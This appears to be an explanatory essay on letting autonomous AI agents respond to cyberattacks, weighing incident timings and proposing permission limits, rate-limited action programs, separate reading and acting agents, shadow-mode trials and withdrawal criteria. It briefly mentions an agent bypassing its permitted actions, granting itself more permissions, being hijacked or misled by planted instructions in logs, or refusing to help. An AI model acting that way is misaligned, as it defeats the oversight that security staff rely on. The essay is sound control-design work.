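The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports the NCSC's warning that AI can already cut attackers' reconnaissance and search for flaws from weeks to minutes. The agency plans to respond with a national system of defensive agents. According to Computer Weekly, these agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person. In July, however, CPO Magazine reported that the NCSC had not said when the project would move beyond a blueprint.

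The threat is growing, though its size is uncertain. Martin wrote in September that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of new patches. By November the NCSC was advising companies on attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks" in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). In December, Haigh wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

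#### Where speed would help

There seem to be no published results from companies that let agents respond to attacks without human approval, but the timing of this year's attacks gives some idea of when a faster response would matter. Suppose a person on call takes 15 minutes to approve an action.

At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to get from one machine to parts of several server clusters, so 15 minutes would have made little difference. In the SAP case, the first victim's stolen data appeared online in under six minutes, so even an autonomous agent would probably have been too late unless the alarm had come almost immediately.

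GhostAction falls in between. The attacker used one account to change 318 repositories in 16 minutes, or about 20 a minute. If the pace was steady and the alarm came immediately, a person who suspended the account after 15 minutes would have protected only about 20 repositories, while an agent that suspended it after one minute would have protected almost 300. Suspending one account is also easy to undo, so refusing all autonomy would be a mistake here.

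The NCSC suggests judging automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Applied to the payroll company, those tests support splitting the responding job:

| Action | What a mistake would do | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one laptop or build server | Interrupt one person or some builds | The agent |
| Suspend one account for 30 minutes | Lock out one engineer for a short time | The agent, and a person decides whether to extend it |
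| Replace the live database password | Possibly stop the payroll service | A person |
| Deploy a patch to all customers | Possibly break every customer's service | A person |
| Delete logs | Destroy evidence permanently | A person, after the investigation |
| Give itself more permissions | Remove the other limits | Never the agent |

The agent should not hold the administrator credentials needed for the actions it may take alone. Instead, it can send requests to a small program that accepts only those actions and limits their number, for example to five account suspensions an hour. The program should refuse to suspend the accounts of staff who are handling the attack. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacked the agent could use it to lock them out.

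The joint guidance recommends separate agents for reading and for acting. At the payroll company, a Mythos model with loosened safeguards could analyse the attacker's logs and malware without being able to change systems. It could pass its conclusions to the other agent in a fixed format, such as an account name and a reason, which would leave less room for planted instructions. An attacker could still trick the model into naming the wrong account, but the limits on suspensions would keep the damage small.

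For the first few months, the agent should only record what it would have done, so that staff can compare its choices with their own. The company should also stage attacks on a copy of its service, including some with misleading text in the logs. About 60 exercises without a serious mistake would be reasonable evidence that the failure rate in similar exercises is below 5%. That may be enough to let the agent impose a 30-minute suspension, but far too little to give it power over the live database.

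The company should withdraw the agent's power to act if it bypasses the list of permitted actions, if staff fail to stop it in a drill, or if its false alarms cause more disruption than the attacks it interrupts. A new model version should go back to only recording its choices until it has passed the same exercises. The security team must keep practising without the agent, because it will need to handle the next attack alone if the agent is suspended or the model refuses to help.
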